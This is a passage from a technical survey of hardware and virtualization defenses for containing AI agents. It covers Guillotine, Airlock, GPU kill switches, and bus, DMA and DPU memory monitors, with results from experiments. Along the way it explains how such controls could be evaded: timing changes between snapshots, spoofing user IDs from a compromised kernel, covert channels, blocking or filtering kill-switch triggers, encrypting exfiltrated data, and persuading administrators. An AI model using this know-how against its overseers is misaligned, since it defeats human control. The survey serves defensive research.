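Guillotine collects evidence and carries out decisions, but relies on a "black-box" detector to recognize misbehavior. Mickens and colleagues suggest that a detector could filter prompts and answers at the ports, or examine the model's internal calculations and interrupt those associated with harmful output. They do not choose between these methods or test them, even though the detector is part of the trusted computing base, along with the hypervisor software, the special chips and the physical safeguards.

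Attacks are hard to detect even with access to what a model writes and does. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time.

If the detector or the administrators raise an alarm, Guillotine can move the model to a stricter isolation level:

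| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more of them |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can inspect them |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before a restart |
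| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

The hypervisor software can tighten the isolation by itself but never relax it. Seven administrators share control of a separate console, where tightening isolation takes three votes and relaxing it takes five. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators to relax its isolation. It would also need five to stop the others from tightening it, because winning over four would leave three who could still vote to do so.

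The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular heartbeat signals. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline, so cutting the link would shut the model down instead of freeing it from supervision.

Mickens and colleagues built no part of this system. They point to existing work that makes some parts plausible, such as small operating system kernels that have been mathematically proven correct, and Apple chips that lock the kernel's code in a similar way. But separating model cores from hypervisor cores would need new processors. The plan also depends on laws that compel companies to run dangerous models on such machines, and on inspectors who visit to check the enclosures and kill switches and make sure nobody has been persuaded to add hardware.

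### Airlock: the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines

Airlock, by contrast, is working software. Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, assume that the agent has escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be malicious and cooperate with the agent.

This is a stronger opponent than in most work on agents and trusted execution environments. *AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) uses protected environments on Arm hardware to keep an agent's components safe from the host and from one another, with less than 5.15% overhead, but its design does not cover a malicious agent. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) checks each of an agent's actions against a policy, using commercial Intel and NVIDIA hardware, but its attacker can only plant malicious instructions in web pages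 and other outside sources, and the models are assumed to be trustworthy.

Airlock puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Arm's architecture already isolates both machines from the host. The trusted firmware creates a region of memory that only these two machines can use, and prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change these settings once the firmware has accepted them. The agent's machine has no independent network card or disk, only a virtual socket device and a virtual file system that the supervisor's machine operates.

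To upload report.txt, the agent first has to open the file. Its kernel sends the request through the shared memory, and a policy engine in the supervisor's machine checks the path against a list of permitted files. The agent then asks for a connection to the outside server. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, opens the connection through its own network card and passes the data on. The supervisor also holds the user's passwords and access keys. The agent gets fake ones, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved destinations, so an agent that found another route to the internet would not have the user's credentials.

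An agent that controls its own kernel can still misreport which user is making a file request. Each request carries user and process numbers, but Abdollahi and colleagues note that these are only unverified reports from the agent's kernel. The policy engine chooses its rules by user number, so a compromised kernel could presumably attach the administrator's number to the agent's request and have it checked against the administrator's rules, which may be looser. It could not exceed the rules for the machine as a whole, because those do not depend on the kernel reporting these numbers accurately.

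The supervisor's machine also does not receive every file read and write. To save time, the kernel on the agent's machine keeps copies of data it has read and collects small writes before sending them on. The supervisor's machine does check permissions when a program opens a file.

### A log that outlives its writer

The supervisor's machine keeps a log of policies, file decisions and network connections. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so if an old record is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The logging service also sends the records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. If an agent later breaks into the supervisor's machine, it can write false entries from then on, but it cannot change the records already in the ledger.

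A new HTTPS connection has to wait until the ledger has confirmed its record, because nobody can take back data once it has left the machine. File accesses, plain web requests and address lookups do not wait, so a successful attack on the supervisor's machine could erase the last few seconds of their records. The service sends file access records every two seconds by default. When nothing happens, it still writes an entry every ten seconds, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

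The log records only part of what the agent did. It summarizes the reads and writes for each open file and leaves out incoming network traffic and calculations inside the agent's machine.

The trusted computing base includes the processor, the platform's firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine: its own Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the software behind the virtual devices and the logging service. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system, of which only 629 are in the trusted firmware. But the Linux kernel is far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor. The kernel also handles input from the agent, so a flaw in it could give the agent control of the supervisor. Protecting the earlier log entries also depends on Microsoft's ledger.

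### What the Airlock prototype measured

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential computing features was available when Abdollahi and colleagues did their experiments. They confirmed that the system worked in QEMU, a program that simulates the features but not their speed. They measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, and emulated the protected environment in software. The timings therefore approximate those of a processor with the features, and the experiments did not test the hardware isolation itself.

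| Measurement | Comparison system | Comparison result | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal between two virtual machines and back | Signals pass through the host | 38.5 µs | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and reply | Both programs in one virtual machine | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | Both programs in one virtual machine | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Local work per agent task | OpenShell in one virtual machine | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
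| Whole agent task | OpenShell in one virtual machine | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

Signals became faster because the firmware delivers them without involving the host. This offsets the overhead of separating the machines when messages are short, but not when they are long. Socket throughput was 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, 51–70% below that of two programs in the same virtual machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. In a test that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing, however, throughput fell by 35% and each write took 2.5 times as long.

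Abdollahi and colleagues ran an agent called OpenClaw on 12 tasks from a public benchmark, six times per configuration. Local work took a third longer under Airlock, but the whole task took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for its model, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Some of the variation came from the agent itself. On disk-heavy tasks, it finished 4% sooner under Airlock because it happened to take fewer steps. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

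These runs did not include the ledger. With the ledger on, the average task took 95.0 seconds. A task opened about 15 new HTTPS connections, and each waited about 259 milliseconds for confirmation, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time. Recording the file accesses added only 0.07 seconds per task.

### What Airlock leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim that Airlock protects against physical attacks or flaws in the processor or its firmware. Both exclusions matter because researchers have found ways to break trusted execution environments. Airlock also doesn't protect against denial of service by the host.

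Some secret communication also remains possible. The agent's machine still has to access a few registers that the host emulates, for example to discover its virtual devices. If the host were cooperating with the agent, the agent could encode a message in the values or timing of these accesses. It could also send messages through the caches and other resources that the two machines compete for.

Airlock also cannot establish the intent behind an action its policy allows, or prevent misuse of an approved service. If the policy lets the agent read build logs and customer records and upload files to a storage service, Airlock would allow it to upload the customer records. The supervisor can inspect more than a network card can, because it has to handle a request unencrypted to insert a password. But the agent can encrypt the records before uploading them, and the checks cover only where the data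 goes.

Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a certain file would stop this upload. Airlock's supervisor could enforce it, since the agent's requests to open files and to make connections both pass through the supervisor's machine. However, the prototype's policies do not connect the two. One lists permitted paths and the other lists permitted destinations. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest combining Airlock with systems that track where data came from. They also suggest moving the supervisor's role to a DPU, the approach NVIDIA promotes in its Sentry architecture.

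### A kill switch on the GPU's memory bus

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a small circuit inside the GPU that disables or throttles computation when it receives a valid trigger. Software has no interface for turning the circuit off. The design addresses the concern that a capable AI could get around safeguards that run as software beside it.

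The circuit watches the data that the GPU writes to memory. It sits after the caches, where neither the operating system nor the model can detect it. It looks for a 64-byte command message that a trusted monitor outside the GPU sends over the memory bus, not for signs of misbehavior.

The message uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method that encrypts data and attaches a tag showing that the sender knew a secret key. The circuit holds the same key and checks the tag. A model without the key would have practically no chance of producing a valid 64-byte block, even if it wrote blocks to memory all day.

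The model could still try copying an old message, so the circuit has a replay counter. In a typical scheme, each message contains a number, and the receiver stores the last number it accepted. If that was 17, it accepts a valid message numbered 18 but rejects another copy of 17. Replay protection is particularly important here because the trigger is a toggle, so one message imposes the restriction and another lifts it. Without a counter, a model that had recorded the message that slowed it down could resend it to restore its speed. The circuit would also have to keep the count through a restart, or old messages would become valid again.

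*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a different protection against replay. Thousands of small security blocks in each chip generate random numbers to prevent the reuse of old licenses, and check each new license with public-key cryptography. The assumed opponent is someone using the chip without permission, perhaps with physical access to it, rather than the AI. A chip that needs a fresh license stops when messages fail to arrive, much as Guillotine goes offline when its heartbeats stop. Forzani's GPU keeps running until a trigger reaches it, so an opponent, whether a person or an AI, can defeat the switch by blocking the trigger.

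The trigger also has to get into the GPU's memory unnoticed, so Forzani implemented a way to hide it in ordinary sentences. A language model converts text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The trigger's bytes are hidden in those numbers, so recovering them requires running the text through a full model. But a test of how predictable the wording is can pick out the sentences, and the decoding program's activity can be distinguished from normal use of the model. An AI that could recognize the sentences might be able to discard them before the trigger reached the bus.

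Forzani implemented the circuit for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in register-transfer-level code, which engineers can use to simulate a circuit and later manufacture it. In verification, the circuit accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and toggled correctly. Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at one gigahertz, and the cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. No manufacturer has built the circuit into a chip.

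*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a Princeton thesis, examines which cuts to a GPU's memory system would throttle its performance most effectively. Malek chose to cut the shared memory banks, which are parts of a small, fast memory. The banks let this memory serve several requests at once, so with fewer banks, more requests have to wait. Malek then designed and evaluated a circuit that removes banks while the GPU is running.

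Neither circuit can judge an AI's behavior. Forzani's circuit can verify that a trigger came from someone with the key, but not that the trigger was justified. The GPU keeps running if the outside monitor misses an attack and stops if the monitor raises a false alarm. Someone who stole the key could also shut down a working system. NVIDIA, which sells GPUs and so has an interest in the question, opposes built-in kill switches partly because they create single points of failure.

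### One upload under the three designs

In the earlier example, where an agent sends 2 MiB of customer records to a stranger's server, the designs would intervene at different moments and with different information.

Guillotine could halt the model's cores and inspect what the model was calculating as it chose the command, perhaps before the command went out. It could also hold the command at a port. Whether it did either would depend on the detector, which is unspecified.

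Airlock would reveal nothing about the model's calculations, but it would block the connection if the server was not on the approved list. Because the user decides in advance which servers to approve, Airlock needs no detector, and it is the only one of the three designs that could block the upload without a further decision at the time.

The Princeton circuit would act only after the outside monitor had detected the upload and sent a trigger. At one gigabit per second, 2 MiB takes about 17 milliseconds to send, so the monitor would have to detect the theft within that time. Even then, the circuit would stop only the GPU. If the agent's model had already issued the command, the program sending the file would continue on its own machine, so the switch is better suited to preventing further commands than to stopping an upload in progress.

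The designs could work together, with Airlock's log supplying evidence to whoever controls the kill switch, but nobody has tested such a combination. The evidence for the separate claims also varies:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Guillotine's separate cores stop leaks through shared caches | Argument from the design |
| Airlock's two virtual machines can run an agent under file and network policies | Running prototype, on simulated and emulated hardware |
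| Airlock adds about 7% to the length of an agent's task, without the ledger | Measurement on a board that lacks the real isolation features |
| Airlock's policies hold after the agent takes over its kernel | Security analysis of the design, assuming sound hardware, firmware and supervisor |
| The Princeton circuit accepts genuine triggers and rejects copies | Verified circuit descriptions for two GPU designs |
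| A monitor can reliably tell when to isolate a model or stop its GPU | No evidence from either Guillotine or the Princeton thesis |

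## Experiments with monitors on the memory bus and the DMA path

Monitors that read a running machine's memory or bus traffic have a long record of working hardware, starting in 2004, unlike the designs for containing AI.

None of the experiments described here involved an AI agent. Most tested monitors against rootkits, programs that an intruder who has taken control of a machine installs to hide processes, files and network connections from its administrator. An agent that had taken over its host's kernel could do the same. The results therefore help to show whether a monitor would detect an agent tampering with the kernel, but they are much less useful for judging whether it would detect an agent misusing commands it has permission to run.

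### Copilot: periodic snapshots from a PCI card

In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) monitored a Linux PC with a plug-in card that had its own processor and memory. The card used PCI, the predecessor of PCIe, and read the PC's memory by DMA without help from the PC's kernel. It sent its reports to a laptop over a separate cable, so a compromised PC could not suppress them. The laptop could also raise an alarm if the reports stopped.

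Every 30 seconds, the card copied selected regions of the kernel, hashed each one, and compared the results with hashes taken when the administrator believed the PC was clean. The regions included the kernel's code, the code of any loaded modules (drivers and other parts added to a running kernel), and the system call table, which lists the address of the function that handles each system call. A rootkit can hide an intruder's files by replacing the address of the function that lists files with the address of its own version.

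Petroni and colleagues tested 12 publicly available rootkits, nearly all of which altered the system call table. Copilot detected each of them within 30 seconds of installation. Because it checked for any change to the protected regions rather than signs of particular rootkits, it could also detect new rootkits that altered the same regions. But it also reported legitimate changes, such as an administrator loading a driver, and a person had to distinguish these from attacks. If the PC was already compromised when the card took its first hashes, Copilot would treat the rootkit's changes as normal.

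The card competed with the processor and the network card for access to memory. With checks every 30 seconds, a web server with 90 simulated clients lost 0.84% of its throughput. The loss rose to 3.8% with checks every 5 seconds and to 13.5% with continuous checks.

### Finding the kernel in physical memory

Copilot had to work out where in memory to look. The kernel's symbol list gives virtual addresses, while a PCI card reads physical ones. For most of the kernel, Linux on 32-bit PCs used a simple rule:

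physical address = virtual address − 0xC0000000

A table at virtual address 0xC0300000 was therefore at physical address 0x00300000. Loaded modules did not follow this rule, so the card read the kernel's page tables by DMA and looked up each page, as the processor would.

The monitor ran on a separate card, which translated virtual addresses itself but relied on page tables that the host's kernel had written. The card could not read the processor registers that determine which page tables are in use, so it could not confirm that it was reading the right ones.

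The card also could not pause the processor or lock the kernel's data. If it read a list while the kernel was updating it, it might get a mix of the old and new versions. Copilot could just reread the module list, which rarely changes, but Petroni and colleagues doubted that rereading would help with the process table, which changes much faster.

### Why snapshots miss short-lived changes

An intruder can also alter the kernel and restore it before the next check. Suppose the monitor takes a snapshot every *T* seconds and a change lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is shorter than *T*. If the timing of the change is unrelated to the timing of the snapshots, the probability of detecting it is:

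*p* = *d* / *T*

With Copilot's 30-second interval, a change lasting 0.3 seconds has a detection probability *p* of 1%. If the intruder repeats the change *n* times at unrelated moments, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 90% after about 230 repetitions.

Petroni and colleagues suggest randomly varying the interval between snapshots. This would stop an intruder from reliably timing changes to fall between them, but it would not raise the average chance of catching a short-lived change. Only more frequent snapshots do that, and they slow the host down.

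Petroni and colleagues also argue that a rootkit that keeps removing itself is less useful to the intruder. This is reasonable for one who wants to stay hidden for weeks, but the argument is weaker for an AI agent, which might need control of the kernel only briefly, for example to delete one log entry.

### Vigilare: snooping on every write

*Vigilare* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2012) proposed monitoring the bus continuously instead of checking memory at intervals. A separate circuit copies transactions as they cross the host's bus, a technique called snooping. Altering the kernel takes at least one write to memory, and restoring it takes another, so a circuit that captures every write can record both, even if they happen between periodic checks.

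*Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) describes the prototypes in detail. The first had two 50-megahertz Leon3 processors. One ran Linux as the host, and the other ran the monitor with its own memory, which the host could not reach. The host's bus could carry a 4-byte address and 4 bytes of data in every clock cycle, which was more than the monitor's processor could analyze. So the snooping circuit discarded everything except writes to protected regions, which were the kernel's code, the system call table and a similar table for interrupts.

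Nothing should write to these regions after startup, so the monitor could treat any write that passed the filter as an attack. It did not need to identify the program responsible or interpret the new data. The rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and comparing addresses is enough to check it.

For comparison, Moon built a snapshot monitor that followed Copilot's design. Hashing one snapshot in software took about 5 seconds, so Moon added a circuit that cut this to 1.3 milliseconds. A test rootkit altered the system call table 500 times, each time restoring it after a set delay of between 10 milliseconds and one second. A standard benchmark measured how much memory bandwidth the host lost to each monitor.

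| Monitor | Changes detected | Memory bandwidth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot every second | At most 5% of those shorter than 50 ms; about half of those lasting 500 ms | About 0.5% at intervals above one second |
| Snapshot every 50 ms | All of those longer than 50 ms | 17.5% on average |
| Snooping | All | No discernible loss |

The detection rates agree with the formula, which gives 5% for a 50-millisecond change and 50% for a 500-millisecond change when snapshots are a second apart. The bandwidth figures are harder to apply to other systems because the host was far slower than a modern server and the protected regions totaled only about 1 megabyte. Moon notes that snapshots of larger regions would have more overhead.

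### Caches, faster processors and blocking

The Leon3 host had a write-through cache, which sends every write to memory immediately. Many faster processors have write-back caches, which keep changed data on the chip and write it to memory later. A snooper on the memory side of such a cache detects a change only when the cache writes it out.

Moon tested this on a development board with a 666-megahertz ARM processor and write-back caches. The bus ran at 120 megahertz and the monitor at 20. The monitor could still keep up because the caches wrote data in 64-byte lines, each in eight parts, and the address of any one part revealed the other seven addresses. It detected all the test changes to the fixed regions and had a negligible effect on performance. As Moon expected, it missed a rootkit that altered only data outside those regions.

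Another prototype could block writes as well as detect them. Its circuit sat between the bus and the memory controller and held each write until it had checked the address. The check added one clock cycle to a memory access that normally took 12. When the processor sent several writes in a burst, the circuit checked each address while the previous write was still in progress, so only the first write was delayed. The prototype blocked every change attempted in the tests, with no visible loss of performance.

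This is good evidence that hardware can block writes at bus speed when the rule is simple. The monitor could also help the host recover by discarding an altered copy of the kernel from a write-back cache, so that the processor would load the intact version from memory.

### KI-Mon: data that is supposed to change

Moon examined ten Linux rootkits. Eight altered at least one of the fixed regions, and the other two altered only data that the kernel itself changes as it runs. A write to that data is not suspicious in itself, so a monitor has to check what the write does.

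In *KI-Mon*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2013) extended the snooping circuit to compare each written value with a list of permitted values. They tested it on the same kind of Leon3 system, with attacks taken from two real rootkits.

One attack replaced the addresses of functions that Linux uses to read files in /proc, a directory that reports running processes and network connections. The legitimate addresses all belong to known file system functions, so KI-Mon stored them and raised an alarm if anything wrote a different address.

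The other attack removed a malicious module from the kernel's list of loaded modules. A list of permitted values could not detect this, because the kernel also removes a module from the list when it unloads it properly. KI-Mon had to check whether the module had really gone:

1. When the bus circuit detected a new entry in the list, the monitor copied the module's code by DMA and computed its hash.
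2. After 30 milliseconds, the monitor read the list again.
3. If the module was missing, the monitor looked in the page tables to see whether the kernel had released its memory.
4. If it had not, the monitor hashed the same memory again. An identical hash meant that the code was still there although the list no longer included it.

KI-Mon detected both attacks. A monitor that relied on snapshots alone used more than 20% of the host's memory bandwidth when the snapshots were less than a millisecond apart. Lee and colleagues also report that the bus circuit reduced the work of the monitor's own processor by six orders of magnitude, because the processor no longer had to keep checking memory for changes.

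Lee and colleagues tested KI-Mon on only two attacks and wrote a rule for each. The rules also depend on how one version of Linux arranges its data, and they acknowledge that kernel updates often change this. KI-Mon therefore narrows the semantic gap one data structure at a time. An engineer could detect an agent granting itself administrator powers by writing a similar rule for the field that gives a process those powers. A rule to detect that a file contains customer records would be much harder to write, because the kernel has no data structure that holds this information.

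### Kargos: checking the processor's address translation

Kargos, also in Moon's thesis, addresses the reliance on the host's memory layout. It combines bus snooping with the branch record that many processors can output through a debugging interface.

Kargos detects intruders who put their own code into memory and make the kernel run it. The kernel has to jump to that code to start it, so Kargos checks the destination of each indirect branch, a jump whose target the program computes as it runs. If the processor is in kernel mode and the destination is outside the kernel's legitimate code, Kargos raises an alarm.

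This check works only if the kernel's virtual addresses still lead to the original code in physical memory. Moon therefore added instructions to the kernel that report the location of its page tables whenever that location changes. Kargos uses the branch record to confirm that these instructions ran without interruption, and it monitors the bus for writes to the page table entries that cover the kernel's code.

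In tests on an ARM system, Kargos caught every code injection attack that Moon tried and slowed the system by about 1%. Unlike Copilot, it requires changes to the host's kernel. *RiskiM* (2019) has a more direct solution, a hardware interface that gives the monitor the processor's internal state. In tests on a system based on RISC-V, an open processor design, it detected attacks that could get past earlier monitors. It needs a processor with that interface, so it can't be added to an existing server as a card.

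Moon acknowledges that published attacks exploit caches or address translation to evade some of these monitors.

*Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues, 2026) cites Kargos as evidence that a monitor outside the processor can work with almost no loss of performance. It describes a similar monitor that holds back the machine's output for a limited time while checking the branch record, so that a slow detector could stop an upload if the check finished in time. The researchers have built parts of the system but have not yet combined them all.

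### BARM: unexplained traffic from devices

The monitors described so far look for changes made by software on the host's processor. Malicious code can also run inside a device, such as a network card, and use DMA to read passwords and keys from the host's memory. Antivirus software on the host does not examine the device's own processor and memory, so it would not find this code.

In *Detecting Peripheral-based Attacks on the Host Memory*, Stewin (2014) built a detector for such attacks called BARM (Bus Agent Runtime Monitor). A "bus agent" here is a device that uses the bus, not an AI agent.

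BARM compares the memory traffic that known activity should cause with the traffic that actually occurs:

1. **Predict.** Estimate how many memory transactions the host's known work should have caused during a short interval. This includes the processor's own accesses and any transfers that the operating system asked the disk, network card and other devices to make.
2. **Measure.** Count the transactions that took place in the same interval.
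3. **Subtract.** Find the traffic that the known work does not explain: *A*(extra) = *A*(measured) − *A*(expected).
4. **Decide.** Compare the result with a tolerance *T*, which allows for small errors in the prediction. If *A*(extra) is greater than *T*, conclude that a device is accessing memory on its own initiative.

Suppose each transaction carries 64 bytes. In one interval, the processor makes 200,000 transactions, the network card delivers 2 MiB of data that the host was expecting, and the disk delivers 1 MiB.

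| Source | Transactions |
|---|---|
| Processor | 200,000 |
| Network card: 2,097,152 bytes ÷ 64 | 32,768 |
| Disk: 1,048,576 bytes ÷ 64 | 16,384 |
| Expected total | 249,152 |
| Measured total | 253,248 |
| Unexplained | 4,096 |

The unexplained transactions could have carried 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB. With a tolerance of 1,000 transactions, BARM would raise an alarm. At that tolerance, it would ignore up to 64,000 bytes of unexplained traffic in each interval.

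To test BARM, Stewin wrote DAGGER, a program that runs on a separate controller built into Intel machines and records keystrokes by reading the host's memory. BARM detected it immediately and stopped the device. Stewin describes the performance overhead as negligible. Because BARM measures continuously, an attack cannot take place between two checks, as it can with Copilot. The experiment used only one malicious program, written by the detector's designer, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

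An IOMMU is the usual protection against this kind of attack. Stewin did not rely on one because researchers had already found ways around IOMMUs, some computers lacked them, and they could slow the machine down. He also pointed out that a card that scans the host for rootkits needs permission to read all of the host's memory, so the IOMMU will let an attacker who takes over the card read all of it too. Installing a monitor like Copilot therefore gives the host's operator another powerful device to protect.

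BARM would probably not detect an agent uploading report.txt. The kernel instructs the network card to send the file, so BARM's prediction includes the transfer and the measured traffic matches it. BARM might help if an agent had altered a device's firmware and was using the device to read memory. Even then, if the prediction depends on the kernel's record of the operations it requested from devices, the operator has to trust the kernel.

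### IMS: a neural network on the on-chip interconnect

Monitors can also look for faulty traffic between the parts of a single chip. Many chips connect their processors, memory controllers and other components with a protocol called AXI (Advanced eXtensible Interface). Each AXI request has header fields such as length, identification number and priority. A faulty or malicious component can block the others by filling in these fields incorrectly, for example by marking all its requests as top priority.

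In *IMS*, Foudhaili, Rencber and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to detect such requests. They ran Linux on a RISC-V system built on a programmable chip and recorded 16,383 normal transactions. They then produced 3,242 malicious ones, with violations such as illegal lengths, duplicate identification numbers and false priorities.

The recordings contained 52 relevant features. Foudhaili and colleagues removed those that were redundant or never changed, then combined the remaining 22 into a smaller set of inputs. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. To fit it on the chip, they stored its weights at low precision and set about 80% of them to zero. The finished monitor used about 9% of the chip's lookup tables, which are its basic logic elements.

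Foudhaili and colleagues report 98.7% detection accuracy, at most 3% added latency and at least 2.5 million inferences per second. In their detailed results, which differ slightly, the version they chose was 99.1% accurate and slowed to 2.45 million inferences per second when the bus was fully loaded. Each inference result took about 1.6 milliseconds to arrive, so a harmful request could take effect well before the alarm.

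The monitor detected 3,193 of the 3,242 malicious transactions, or 98.5%. Those 3,242 were all the malicious transactions in the dataset, and Foudhaili and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the data. The result therefore seems to include many transactions from the training data, and the network's detection rate on new attacks could be lower.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. In the same results, 96.4% of the transactions that the monitor flagged were malicious, which implies about 119 false alarms, or roughly 0.7% of the normal transactions. At 2.5 million normal transactions per second, that rate would produce about 18,000 false alarms every second. An operator would have to combine many results before acting, for example by raising an alarm only when one component sends a long run of suspicious requests.

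IMS detects malformed protocol traffic, so it does not catch an agent misusing valid requests. When an agent reads report.txt and uploads it, the processor, storage controller and network card exchange correctly formed messages, which IMS should not flag, whatever the file contains.

### BlueGuard: reading the host from a DPU

Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues (2025) returned to Copilot's approach in *BlueGuard*, with much more powerful hardware. Their monitor runs on an NVIDIA BlueField-2 DPU and reads the host's memory by DMA. Eight of the nine authors work at NVIDIA, which sells these DPUs.

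Cloud companies often inspect virtual machines from the hypervisor, but this takes processor time from the virtual machines and cannot check the hypervisor itself or a server that runs without one. A DPU can inspect all three without using the host's processor.

To find out what the host is doing, the DPU has to interpret kernel data structures. Linux, for example, keeps a record for each process, with its name, number and owner, and a pointer to the next record. A monitor starts at a known address, reads the first record, follows the pointer to the second, and continues until it returns to the start. Other structures describe the loaded modules, open files and network connections. The monitor needs the exact layout of each record, which can differ between kernel versions.

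Following pointers is slow because each read has to finish before the next address is known. If a read took 2 microseconds, reading a list of 400 processes would take 0.8 milliseconds, and the kernel might change the list meanwhile. BlueGuard can work on other tasks during each read, such as inspecting another virtual machine. Orenbach and colleagues report that it can inspect a machine in microseconds and monitor tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host.

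BlueGuard also uses a technique called delta introspection to detect changes in the host's state more quickly. For example, if a monitor already has a list of 400 processes and one more starts, it can save time by analyzing only the new one.

Orenbach and colleagues report that BlueGuard detected changes 4.3 times as fast as "prior work", but their abstract does not name the system they compared it with. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether that system was, for example, another DPU-based monitor or a slow hypervisor tool.

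Faster reading makes short-lived changes easier to catch, but it does not remove the gap between snapshots. If a DPU checked a structure every 10 milliseconds, it would have a 10% chance of catching a change that lasted one millisecond. Vigilare's circuit could catch such a change because it received the writes themselves, but it had to be part of the host's hardware. A DPU is easier to deploy because many data center servers already have one.

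Because the host's traffic passes through the DPU, BlueGuard can also isolate an infected machine from the network. This would stop an agent from sending more data or attacking other servers.

NVIDIA offers related tools commercially. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes a program on a DPU that hashes the read-only memory of a process on the host and rechecks it at intervals, much as Copilot did with the kernel. NVIDIA says another product, DOCA Argus, converts host memory into lists of processes, threads and files.

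These tools could reveal that an agent had altered a security program or started an unexpected process, but not that it had misused an ordinary, unmodified program.

### Encrypted memory and encrypted PCIe links

A monitor that analyzes memory contents needs to receive them in readable form. Encryption can prevent this, depending on where the monitor sits and what the encryption protects.

Many server processors can encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor. A tap on the wires to the chips then captures the data only as ciphertext, although it may still record addresses and timing. A DPU can often still read the data, because its requests go through the memory controller, which decrypts it.

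A trusted execution environment is more restrictive. If a device tries to read the private memory of a protected virtual machine, the hardware blocks the read or returns ciphertext. A DPU working for the host's operator can therefore no longer read that machine's process list or hash its kernel's code.

PCIe links can be encrypted too. This prevents a tap on the link from reading the traffic, but not a DPU at the end of the link, which has the key for its own connection.

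| Monitor | Ordinary memory encryption | Private memory of a protected virtual machine | Encrypted PCIe link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on the wires to the memory chips | Contents hidden | Contents hidden | No effect |
| Tap on a PCIe link | No effect on device traffic | Captures only what the virtual machine shares with devices | Contents hidden |
| DPU reading memory by DMA | Usually readable | Contents hidden or access blocked | Readable at the DPU |

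A snooper inside the processor could avoid the problem if it read traffic before encryption. Vigilare's circuit was in a similar position, between the host's bus and its memory controller. But only the chip's manufacturer could add such a circuit, and anyone who gained control of it could read the data the encryption was meant to protect.

Memory encryption conflicts with introspection because encryption keeps the host's operator from reading a virtual machine's memory, while introspection requires the operator, or a device working for the operator, to read it. A monitor inside the protected virtual machine could read the memory, but it would be exposed to an agent that took over the kernel there. Airlock avoids the conflict by checking the agent's files and connections instead of its memory.

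The best choice depends on who owns the server. A company that runs agents on its own hardware could leave their memory readable and inspect it from a DPU. If the company rents the server from a cloud provider, leaving the memory readable would also let the provider read whatever the agents are working on.

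## Experiments with CPU event counters and instruction traces

A monitor on the memory bus receives only the traffic that leaves the processor, while performance counters and instruction traces record activity inside it. Security researchers have used counters mostly to recognize malware by its effect on the processor, and traces to check whether a program follows only the paths its code allows. The experiments described here used malware, known exploits and ordinary benchmark programs, not AI agents, so applying the results to agents requires further argument.

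### Recognizing malware from counter readings

*On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (Demme, Maycock and colleagues, 2013) argued that it is hard to hide what a malicious program does by disguising its code. A program that secretly records a phone's location has to wait for satellite signals, decode them, store the result and send it somewhere. Each phase has its own pattern of cache misses, branches and arithmetic, and rewriting the code should not change that pattern much.

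Demme and colleagues collected 503 malicious programs, nearly all for Android phones, and 210 harmless ones. On an Android test board, a kernel module read six counters every 25,000 clock cycles. They used the readings to train several standard classifiers, which learn from labeled examples how to sort new ones. Where a malware family had several variants, they trained on a third of them and tested on the rest. The harmless programs in the test were also new to the classifiers.

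For some malware, the classifiers reached nearly 90% accuracy with 3% false positives, but results varied widely between malware families. With up to 10% false positives, the detector flagged 96.6% of the threads (separately scheduled parts of a program) from the AnserverBot family, but only two of the eight from DogWars.

These figures are for whole threads. When Demme and colleagues tried to classify single readings, or the short periods between the kernel's switches from one program to another, they got too many false alarms. A detector that has to collect readings for longer may not reach a decision until an upload is over. The results also depended a good deal on one Android system program, netd, and were worse without it. Netd accounted for most of the harmless activity in the test, and the classifiers recognized it very well.

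Rootkits were harder to detect. Demme and colleagues ran four common Linux commands, including the ones that list files and processes, before and after installing two rootkits. A rootkit intercepts other programs as they run rather than running as a separate program, so it changes their counter readings only slightly. This is discouraging for agent monitoring, because hidden changes to the operating system are what the operator most needs to find.

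### Testing on unfamiliar programs

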